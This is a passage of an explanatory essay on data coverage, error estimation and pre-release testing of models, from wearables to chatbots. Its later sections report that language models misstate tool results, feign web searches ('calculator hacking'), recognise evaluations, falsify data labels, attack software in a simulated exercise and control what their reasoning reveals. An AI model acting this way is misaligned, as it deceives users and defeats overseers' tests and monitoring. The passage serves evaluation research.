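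To show why gaps matter, Asudeh and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which points in a picture belonged to a cat. They sampled about 11,000 labelled points and removed those in a patch around one ear. The best classifier's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 95% overall but 62% inside the patch, because its boundary ran straight across the gap and cut off the ear. When they put the points back, the classifier missed less than 2% of the cat inside the patch. If the patch had been entirely inside the cat's body, the classifier could have got it right without any examples there, so coverage alone can't show whether a gap will cause errors.

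The same paper also shows that a large uncovered region can matter little. In a table of about 458,000 US flights, more than 98% of the space of possible values was uncovered, but all 200 flights that Asudeh and colleagues drew at random were covered, because most combinations of delay and flying time hardly ever happen. Measures that give every combination or region equal weight can therefore show a huge gap when blind-spot mass is close to zero. They can also show full coverage of pairs when the most common condition is missing, as with the camera's clear-day city drives.

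### Coverage in a learned feature space

Photographs often lack labels for factors such as weather or road type. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) learn the factors from the images. They train a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers that roughly follow a bell curve. They treat each number as a factor, divide its range into, for example, 20 equally probable intervals, and count the combinations of intervals from three factors that appear in a set of test images. For simple pictures of white shapes, the learned numbers roughly correspond to position, size, rotation and shape. A filter first discards images unlike the training data so that random noise can't raise the score.

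The measure responds more to variety than to volume. In one experiment with the white shapes, adding about 12,000 images of a new size raised coverage from 61% to 71%, while adding about 221,000 images of sizes already present raised it only to 63%. Dola and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between a test set's coverage and the number of errors it exposed. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because each test set contained the previous one plus more images, so both numbers could only stay the same or rise.

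DataEval, a Python library for checking image data sets, finds poorly covered images by counting neighbours in a learned space. DataEval's *Coverage* gives the example of a data set with many cows but only one or two on beaches. By default, DataEval looks for 20 neighbours and adjusts the radius so that 1% of the images count as uncovered. The result is a ranking of the most isolated images. The 1% doesn't measure whether the data is good, because it stays the same however many images the developers add. DataEval's tutorial *How to detect undersampled data subsets* applies the method to 2,000 MNIST digits and flags some oddly written 5s and 7s, but warns that some flagged digits may just be outliers.

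Both methods learn what inputs look like from data already collected, so they can't replace a list of intended conditions. DataEval can flag the only image of a cow on a beach, but not the absence of such images. If every training image was taken by day, the filter that Dola and colleagues use might discard night images as unrealistic. Developers can look for missing conditions by obtaining a few examples of each condition on their list, encoding them in the same way, and counting their neighbours in the training data.

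### Scenario coverage for automated driving

Makers of automated vehicles already write such a list. The *operational design domain* is the written statement of the conditions they designed a driving system for, such as types of road, weather, times of day and traffic. To measure how well recorded driving represents it, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, sort the recordings into scenario categories, such as another car cutting in, and add tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". They then count the scenarios for each pairing of category and tag:

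coverage(n) = sum of min(n, count) over all pairings / (n × number of pairings)

Here n is the number of scenarios required for each pairing. Scenarios beyond n don't add to a pairing's count, so thousands of ordinary scenarios can't make up for a shortage of unusual ones.

They applied this to more than 200,000 scenarios from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, using 10 categories and 18 tags. Each of the 180 category-tag pairings had at least 10 scenarios, so coverage was 100% at n = 10. The rarest pairing, in which a vehicle changed lanes ahead of another while a nearby vehicle moved to the right, had 12. At n = 100, coverage calculated from the published counts is about 97%. None of the tags described weather, light or the road, so these figures don't measure coverage of driving in rain or at night.

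The same paper also checks the categories against the recordings. About 75% of recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list, and adding a category for no vehicle ahead would have raised the figure to 100%. This check can reveal omissions from the list if the recordings contain what was omitted. The categories must also be specific, since "driving on a motorway" would cover every moment in HighD.

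Labelling this much driving by hand is expensive. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) started from 10,000 scenes that a mostly automated system had labelled with 68 types of conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path. It used 8,000 of these to train a large vision-language model, which then labelled another 80,000 scenes. A smaller model learned to reproduce the large model's labels from features that the vehicle's own software already computes. The smaller model had an average F1 of 0.80, against 0.84 for the large one, and took 7 seconds per scene instead of 69. On average, nearly one in five of the conflicts it reported was wrong, and a few such errors would be enough to make a category with no real examples look covered.

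A vehicle may also encounter conditions outside its design domain. De Gelder and colleagues call the conditions it actually encounters the *target operational domain* and leave measuring the difference between the two domains to future research.

### Rerunning the checks on deployment inputs

Set-difference coverage is the easiest of these measures to rerun after release, using a batch of recent inputs as the target. It needs every factor's value for every input, and some factors may depend on the correct label. In the MNIST experiment, two of the four factors came from the digit's label, so without labels each image would have had one pair of factors to check instead of six. Factors such as time of day, sensor position and brightness don't require labels.

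The set difference gives a combination seen once as much weight as one seen a thousand times. It can also rise just because a longer log contains more rare combinations, so developers should compare batches of equal size. The share of *inputs* with at least one uncovered combination is more informative. In the MNIST experiment, that share was under 2% at 15° and 32% at 90°.

Neighbour counts can also be rerun on new inputs. Asudeh and colleagues work out the uncovered region in advance, so the software can check each input without searching all the training data. In a learned feature space, the encoder and the radius must stay as they were at release. If DataEval adjusted its radius for every batch, it would report 1% of inputs as uncovered each time. Dola and colleagues' method needs more computing, mainly for its filter, which took over two hours for 10,000 small images, while encoding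 them took seconds. A faster filter cut the total time by more than 90% on another data set.

The check against scenario categories can be repeated after release if a model like SCOUT labels the new driving. A growing share of driving time outside every category would suggest that the list is out of date. Plain combinatorial coverage is less useful on deployment inputs, because a low score may only mean that some conditions, such as snow, haven't occurred yet. Recalculating it for the training data is useful whenever the developers add a factor. Until the wristband's developers add "pushing something", a walk with a pushchair could be counted as ordinary walking, both before and after release.

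## From example counts to expected error

The wristband's training data contained four examples of walking behind a pushchair, and the model got 60% of such inputs wrong. Nobody could have worked out that error rate from the count alone, because another model might have learned enough from ordinary walking to do well with the same four examples. To estimate an error rate from a count of examples, developers need to know or assume how accurate the model is where examples are scarce.

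### The accuracy formula

Pal and colleagues link coverage to accuracy with a formula in which B is the blind-spot mass:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on supported states + B × accuracy on under-supported states

If B is 10%, and the model is right for 98% of inputs from supported states and 60% of the rest, its accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

They call this a ceiling that coverage imposes on accuracy, but it is a ceiling only if one assumes a limit on the accuracy for under-supported states. Their proof uses only the law of total probability, which holds for any division of the inputs into two groups, such as those that arrive on Tuesdays and those that arrive on other days. If the assumed limit is 60%, a model that is perfect everywhere else can reach 96% accuracy when B is 10%. For the finely divided wrist data, where B was 94.9%, a limit of 60% gives a ceiling of 62%, and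 a limit of 95% gives a ceiling of just over 95%.

Pal and colleagues plot a ceiling that falls as τ rises, but they don't state the accuracy they assumed for under-supported states. Raising τ doesn't change an existing model. It only moves some states from the first term of the formula to the second. Because those states have more examples than the ones already there, the average accuracy in the second term will usually rise. If the assumed accuracy stays fixed instead, the ceiling falls even though the model performs no worse.

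### What a held-out test already includes

When there is no distribution shift, developers don't need to adjust the test score for blind-spot mass, because errors in under-supported states have already lowered the score in proportion to how often those states occur. Out of 1,000 held-out examples from the same distribution, about 100 will come from under-supported states, and the model will get about 60 of them right. It will get about 882 of the other 900 right, for a total of 942, or the same 94.2%. The model can still be unreliable in many of its operating conditions despite scoring well on a standard test, as Pal and colleagues point out.

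This argument requires held-out examples that are independent of the training data. For PAMAP2, Pal and colleagues used 70% of each activity's windows for training and 30% for testing. If they assigned the overlapping windows at random, about nine in ten test windows shared readings with a training window. A score from such a test poorly predicts how the model will perform on people who aren't in the training data.

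The breakdown is still useful because it shows where the errors are. In the example, 40 of the 58 expected errors come from the 10% of inputs in under-supported states. It also shows which states the test can't measure. The 100 test cases from under-supported states may be spread over 60 different states. Together they give an accuracy of 60%, with a margin of about 10 points either way, but one or two cases per state are too few to measure accuracy for any single state.

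Developers can also use the breakdown to estimate how much a shift in inputs would lower overall accuracy. Accuracy is 38 points lower in under-supported states than in the others, so each percentage point of inputs that moves into them lowers overall accuracy by 0.38 points. If their share of inputs rose from 10% to 25%, overall accuracy would fall from 94.2% to 88.5%. This estimate assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same. It will be too optimistic if the extra inputs come mostly from the states where the model is least accurate, as they would if the wristband became popular with new parents.

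### Choosing the support threshold

Pal and colleagues advise setting τ at the minimum support needed for the desired reliability, but they don't explain how to find it. One way is to fit a learning curve, which shows how error falls as the number of training examples grows. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a curve for groups within a data set that also works for states:

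error in a state ≈ a·m^(−p) + b·n^(−q) + c

Here m is the number of training examples from the state and n is the number in the whole data set. The second term accounts for what the model learns from other states, and c is the error that remains however much data the developers collect. They can estimate the constants by choosing a state with many examples, such as climbing stairs, and retraining the model with 10, 30, 100 and 300 of those examples.

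Suppose that the wristband's curve, at its current total number of examples, is 5% + 110%/√m. Four examples give an error of 60%, as with the pushchairs. If the developers will accept an error of 15%, τ should be 121. If they will accept only 10%, it should be 484. On this curve, no number of examples would bring the error down to 5%. With a single example the curve gives an impossible error of 115%, which is why Rolf and colleagues apply theirs only above a minimum number of examples.

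The threshold therefore depends on the task and how much error its users can tolerate. Pal and colleagues compared wrist movements and hospital diagnoses at τ = 5, but a model may not learn equally well from five windows of movement and five admissions.

Rolf and colleagues also show that developers who care only about overall accuracy should often over-represent rare groups. Suppose two groups follow the same curve with p = ½, and one makes up 5% of the population. Overall error is lowest when that group supplies about 12% of the training data, because an extra example lowers error more in a group with few examples.

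These curves are hard to fit well. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) warns that some estimators used to fit them are justified only for large samples and are questionable with only a few data points. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that power-law fits for subgroups varied widely after small changes in the data, so they used straight lines instead.

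Their experiments also show that one threshold may not suit every state. They fine-tuned models on data sets of equal size, varying a subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source. Both models had already been trained on a random subset of the original data, so even at 0% the subgroup wasn't entirely new to them.

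Alloula and colleagues found that the distance between the model's internal representations of subgroups helped predict which subgroups needed their own examples. It was a better predictor than how rare a subgroup had been in the earlier training data or how badly the starting model did on it, neither of which was reliable. If a model represents pushchair walks much like ordinary walks, ordinary walks can probably stand in for them in training, but the developers still need labelled pushchair walks to check the model's answers.

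### How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose a model's true error rate in some state is 1%. The probability that it gets all n independent test cases right is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 299. If a model passes all 299 tests, its developers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its error rate in that state is below 1%.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Test cases needed without an error |
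|---|---|
| Error below 10% | 29 |
| Error below 1% | 299 |
| Error below 0.1% | 2,995 |

If no errors are allowed, the number of test cases needed is roughly three divided by the error rate. If the developers plan to allow one error, they need 473 cases to support the claim that the error rate is below 1%. They have to decide this in advance, because adding tests after a failure until the result is good enough would invalidate the confidence level.

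Pal and colleagues tested their own wrist data with five windows per activity. Getting all five right would show only that the error rate for that activity is below 45%. Under their finer definition of states, at least 397 states were under-supported. Showing that the error rate is below 1% in each would take almost 119,000 test windows, about 70 times as many windows as they had in total.

Finding these cases by random sampling takes a lot of labelling. Pushchairs make up 5% of the wristband's inputs, so the developers would have to label about 6,000 random inputs to find 299 pushchair examples. For a state that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, they would have to label about 300,000. Recording the state deliberately takes less work, but the recordings have to come from many people and places.

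### The risk left after full scenario coverage

Makers of automated vehicles often test scenarios chosen for their difficulty, because they could have to drive millions or billions of miles to encounter dangerous situations on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that even 100% coverage of such scenarios leaves the probability of a crash unknown. To calculate it, makers need to know the failure rate in each kind of scenario and how often each kind occurs on the road. They can then combine these in the same weighted average as the wristband's errors.

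Coverage does not provide either number. The motorway recordings that de Gelder and colleagues analysed had full coverage when the requirement was ten scenarios for each pairing of category and tag. But if a vehicle passed ten independent tests of one pairing, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate for that pairing was below 26%.

Covering more scenarios doesn't always find the most important faults either. Zhao and colleagues compare two ways of finding a single fault, which the makers then fix. In an invented example of their model, the makers run 10,000 tests and the fault causes one failure in 10,000 ordinary scenarios. With tests drawn at random from ordinary driving, the chance of missing it is 37%. The alternative is to divide the tests equally among 100 types of scenario, only one of which can trigger the fault:

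| Share of driving that is the faulty type | Failures within that type | Chance that 100 tests of it miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 95% |

Dividing the tests equally among types works far better in the first case, because random driving rarely encounters the faulty type. In the second case, the faulty type is common, and equal division uses most of the tests on other types.

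The number of faults found is also a poor measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused, on average, one failure per 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those would improve safety less than fixing one fault that caused a failure every five years.

Simulated tests add more uncertainty, because a vehicle may fail more or less often in the simulator than on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the two failure rates on a limited set of real scenarios before relying on simulation, and repeating the comparison as road data comes in. If failures are very rare, the real sample will probably contain none, so a close match can't show that the simulator is accurate.

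### Facts seen once and errors by language models

For some tasks, theory can provide the missing figure for accuracy on unseen inputs. For example, a language model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in its training data. If the date never appeared in that data, the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) combine this with the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a *base model* (one that has only learned to imitate its training text) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model needn't get those particular facts wrong, because their share is used only to estimate the missing mass.

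The theorem states that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. Each question has at least k possible wrong answers, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the data. For birthdays k is 364, so the first correction is only about half a percentage point. The second can be much larger. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error is about 18% with 100 million examples but under 8% with one million. With 1,000 examples, the second correction exceeds 200%, so the theorem gives no useful minimum.

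The result depends on several assumptions:

- The right answers are random and unrelated to one another, so the model can't infer one from the rest.
- The training data contains no errors, and each fact has only one wording.
- Questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training.
- The model is well calibrated, which standard training on text encourages.

Kalai and colleagues expect the true error rate to be higher when there are errors in the data or several wordings per fact. The theorem doesn't carry over to the wristband, mainly because of the first assumption. The wristband's model can learn about one kind of walking from another, so it doesn't have to guess just because it has no examples of a movement.

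A model can be inaccurate even when few facts appear only once in its training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, gives the example of references to books and articles. Real references usually appear in several places, yet models have often produced fake ones, perhaps because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

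The minimum also disappears if the model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent a fact. Such a system is consistent with the theorem because it would not be calibrated to its training text. Further training of the base model can also change its calibration.

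Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced the link between facts seen once and false statements in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The paper also showed that no general lower bound on the rate of false statements could be much higher than the share of facts seen once. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that developers can estimate rates of false statements from simple statistics of the training data if the model is calibrated well enough.

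In experiments, the share of facts seen only once predicted the trend in false statements better than their exact rate. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from zero to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from zero to about 50%. The rate could stay below the share without contradicting the theorem because miscalibration rose too. They also made models overconfident about some facts by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, so developers can go below the minimum that applies to a calibrated model.

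### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

By the zero-failure calculation, a model that passes 900 tests without a failure could still fail up to about 300 times in 90,000 uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) narrow this uncertainty by measuring how close each test came to failing. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that got a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability* and estimate it by sampling many answers or from the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful output.

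Their forecast uses the ten queries with the highest probabilities of producing a harmful answer. They transform each probability p into −log(−log p), plot it against the logarithm of how rare queries at least that risky are, and extend a straight line through the points. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of about 10%. The developers could forecast this even though none of their 1,000 tests had produced a harmful answer.

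Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests on the riskiest single query, 72% were that close. Large misses among the rest raised the average error to a factor of about 50, though most of the probabilities involved were tiny. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of those tests, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

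Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a key word. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some query's probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as future queries. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial release to make this more likely. But attackers can change their approach once they see how a model responds, and users may find new uses for it. The experiments covered at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while a widely used model may receive billions a day. A fit to ten points can miss a change in the trend beyond them, so the researchers propose continuing to measure the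 highest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast with live queries.

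## Trying a model on real traffic before release

Jones and colleagues' forecasts need realistic queries. Developers can get these before a general release by replaying inputs that an earlier model received, by running the new model alongside the process it would join without using the new model's outputs, or by letting a few people use it first.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot reproduce |
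|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Stored inputs from an earlier model | The new model's answers to old inputs | Users' reactions to the new model, and new uses they find for it |
| Silent running | Live inputs | Answers that nobody acts on, to compare with what happens | What people do when they see the answers |
| Limited rollout | Live inputs from a few users | Answers in real use, with users' reactions and any harm | Very rare failures, slow changes in behaviour, and users unlike the first ones |

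People in a limited rollout already depend on the model's answers, so for them it is a release.

### Replaying old inputs

Suppose the wristband's developers have a new version of their model and a month of unlabeled sensor readings from people who wore the wristband with the old version. They can run both models on the readings and count how often the two disagree. If the models disagree on 3% of windows, their error rates can differ by at most three percentage points, because wherever they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If the old model's error rate on these readings is 8.5%, the new one's must be between 5.5% and 11.5%. The developers need to label only the windows where the models disagree to find out which is better.

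Replay works well for a wristband because people move their arms in much the same way whatever label it shows. But a chatbot user's next message depends on the last reply, so once the new model gives a different reply, the rest of the stored conversation no longer follows from it.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's researchers deal with this problem by replacing only one reply per conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

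1. They pick user messages at random from the previous model's recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for a language model that grades the replies, and count how many it flags. The share flagged is the forecast.
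5. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. For GPT-5.4, the study forecast 20 categories of behaviour, including hateful content and false claims about using tools.

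OpenAI already had a test made of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It covered nine of the categories, all for harmful content. Across the three model changes, 13 of the rates in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13, and the older test did so for 7. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremist content, where it found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change.

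A much simpler forecast did about as well overall. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in eight. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5 times in every one of those categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be. However, a forecast of no change can never warn of an increase, and the simulation did give some useful warnings. These are four of the results, as rates per 100,000 replies:

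| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low. It implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but the behaviour tripled.

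OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts of how often behaviours would occur had a median error of 1.5 times, equivalent to forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when the true rate was 10. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are over a hundred times more common than others, and a forecast can score well just by getting that broad order right.

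The researchers registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The March forecasts beat the older test in seven of nine categories, but the difference in average score was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

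The automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This was the only significant new misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases, so there is little evidence of how well the audit finds rarer ones. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no example.

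### Changed inputs and an imperfect test environment

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, which changes p(x), the share of each kind of input in the formula for error in use. It can also be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, which gives the formula the wrong e(x), the error rate for each kind of input.

To separate errors caused by the conversations from errors caused by the test environment, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, using GPT-5.4's own conversations in place of GPT-5.2's. The model and environment were the same in both simulations, so any difference between their results came from the conversations. Any difference between the rates in the second simulation and those in real use came from the environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the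 worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a web search may return different pages a month later and a file may have changed or no longer exist.

Changes in inputs mattered less in this test partly because successive GPT-5 models were used in the same product. The researchers warn that their results do not show how well the method would work if a new model let people do something quite different. Misbehaviour rates also typically varied more from week to week under the same model than they changed between models, so using the most recent conversations might help. The latest GPT-5.2 conversations used for the GPT-5.4 forecast were from 31 January, almost six weeks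 before the forecast period began.

Coding agents are especially hard to simulate because they edit files, run commands and send requests over a network. Giving an unreleased model real access could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

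### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and, separately, for any mention of how humans might grade or monitor it.

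| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Remarks about an alignment test | Thoughts about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

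The first column of figures shows what a model can work out when asked. The other two show what it considers without being asked, which is more likely to affect its behaviour. The copy mostly recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

The simulated conversations raised slightly less suspicion of testing than real ones, which may mean that they lacked something. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that models often mention tests when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, and thinks this explains the lower rate in simulations that do not imitate tools.

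The match was worse for a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulating 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, against 73 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This is reassuring, but a model may have suspected an evaluation without writing it down, and OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

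Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same difficulty. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Apollo cautioned that because Astra was aware of being tested, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

Bad results are also weaker evidence if the model may have recognized the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects in a simulated cybersecurity exercise. Astra often considered that the projects might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its behavior. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake is less dangerous than one that would knowingly attack real ones, but it could still mistake a real target for a fake one.

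### Running silently beside the existing process

Hospitals often have no earlier model whose inputs they can replay, but they can test a new model in a *silent trial*. The model receives each patient's data as it arrives, while staff treat the patient as usual without seeing the model's answer. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists other uses of such a trial, including choosing the thresholds for risk categories and checking that the software fits into the hospital's systems.

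Silent running also gives cleaner labels than real use, because staff don't see the model's warnings. If they did, they might intervene in response, and the intervention could hide whether the warning was right.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that searches doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 older notes, its F1 score was 0.92 for current side effects and 0.91 for past ones. They then ran it silently for three months in 2025 on 884 new notes, and the scores were 0.72 and 0.79. The scores from the silent run combine labels for severity, cause and certainty, so they are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones. However, the system scored at least 0.91 on each kind of label in the older notes, so combining them probably explains little of the fall.

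Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to newer note templates, different writing habits and a wider range of cases than in the development data, but they did not measure how much each contributed. They had also refined the system's instructions on just 26 notes, all from patients with the same side effect.

A silent trial can also confirm earlier results. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, built a model that predicts EGFR gene mutations from images of lung tumours, to avoid some of the rapid genetic tests that use up scarce tissue. They fixed the model's thresholds on earlier cases, then ran it silently for four months on 197 samples. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random tumour with the mutation above a random one without it, was 0.890, compared with 0.896 on the earlier cases.

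With the strictest thresholds, 25% of rapid tests appeared avoidable in the earlier cases and 18% in the silent trial. With the loosest, the figure was 43% in both. The hospital was already doing full genetic sequencing, which gave the correct answers after a median of 18 days. Few silent trials get such reliable labels so soon.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out that how long a trial must run depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If 2% of patients have the outcome, a hospital needs almost 15,000 patients to observe the 299 cases required to claim that the model misses fewer than 1% of cases. If the model predicts death within six months, the last labels arrive six months after the last prediction.

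Developers also need to measure things that staff can use. Lana Tikhomirov, an author of a review of silent trials, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that some trials reported metrics with no clinical use. Ward staff can't tell from an AUC, for example, how many alerts to expect each day. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* includes alert frequency and results for patient subgroups among the core evidence from a silent trial.

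A silent trial can't show what people will do with the model's answers. Gallifant and colleagues studied this separately by having 17 clinical research staff review notes with and without the system's suggestions, in random order. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242 and raised the share of notes on which staff got every current severity grade right from 19% to 26%. Staff also agreed with one another much more often. The researchers warn that this could partly be because staff accepted the same suggestions, including wrong ones, without checking them.

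### Starting with a few users

A limited rollout shows how people react to a model, but it exposes some of them to the model's failures. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Use inside the company was restricted at first and then widened. The public launch, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, started with a limited set of organisations and was due to extend to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

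The size of a rollout determines which failures it can reveal. If 1,000 people each sent a chatbot ten messages a day for a week, a behaviour as common as calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 would occur about 25 times in the 70,000 messages. One that occurs once in 200,000 messages would have only a 30% chance of appearing. A week is also too short to find out about most card fraud, or for loan applicants to discover which shoes improve their chances with a lender's model.

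The first users may also differ from later ones. Staff at an AI company write more code than most people, and OpenAI treats its simulation of internal coding as evidence mainly about internal use. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing the first users at random from everyone who will eventually get the model. They can compare these users with everyone else over the same weeks, so that ordinary weekly variation affects both groups.

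Random assignment is also the best way to find out whether a model helps the people who use it. In a trial described in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, researchers randomly assigned clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya to a medical records system with or without an AI tool that suggested diagnoses and treatments. The clinicians saw more than 9,600 patients. A silent trial could have measured the accuracy of the suggestions, but not whether seeing them improved clinicians' decisions.

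### Without an earlier product

A developer releasing its first chatbot has no conversations of its own to replay, but it can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this by regenerating the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what they wrote.

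Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to give a rough idea of which problems will be common, but it is weak support for choosing between two similar models. The WildChat conversations came from people using OpenAI's models, so they may be a poorer guide to another company's product. They are also unlikely to help much with coding agents.

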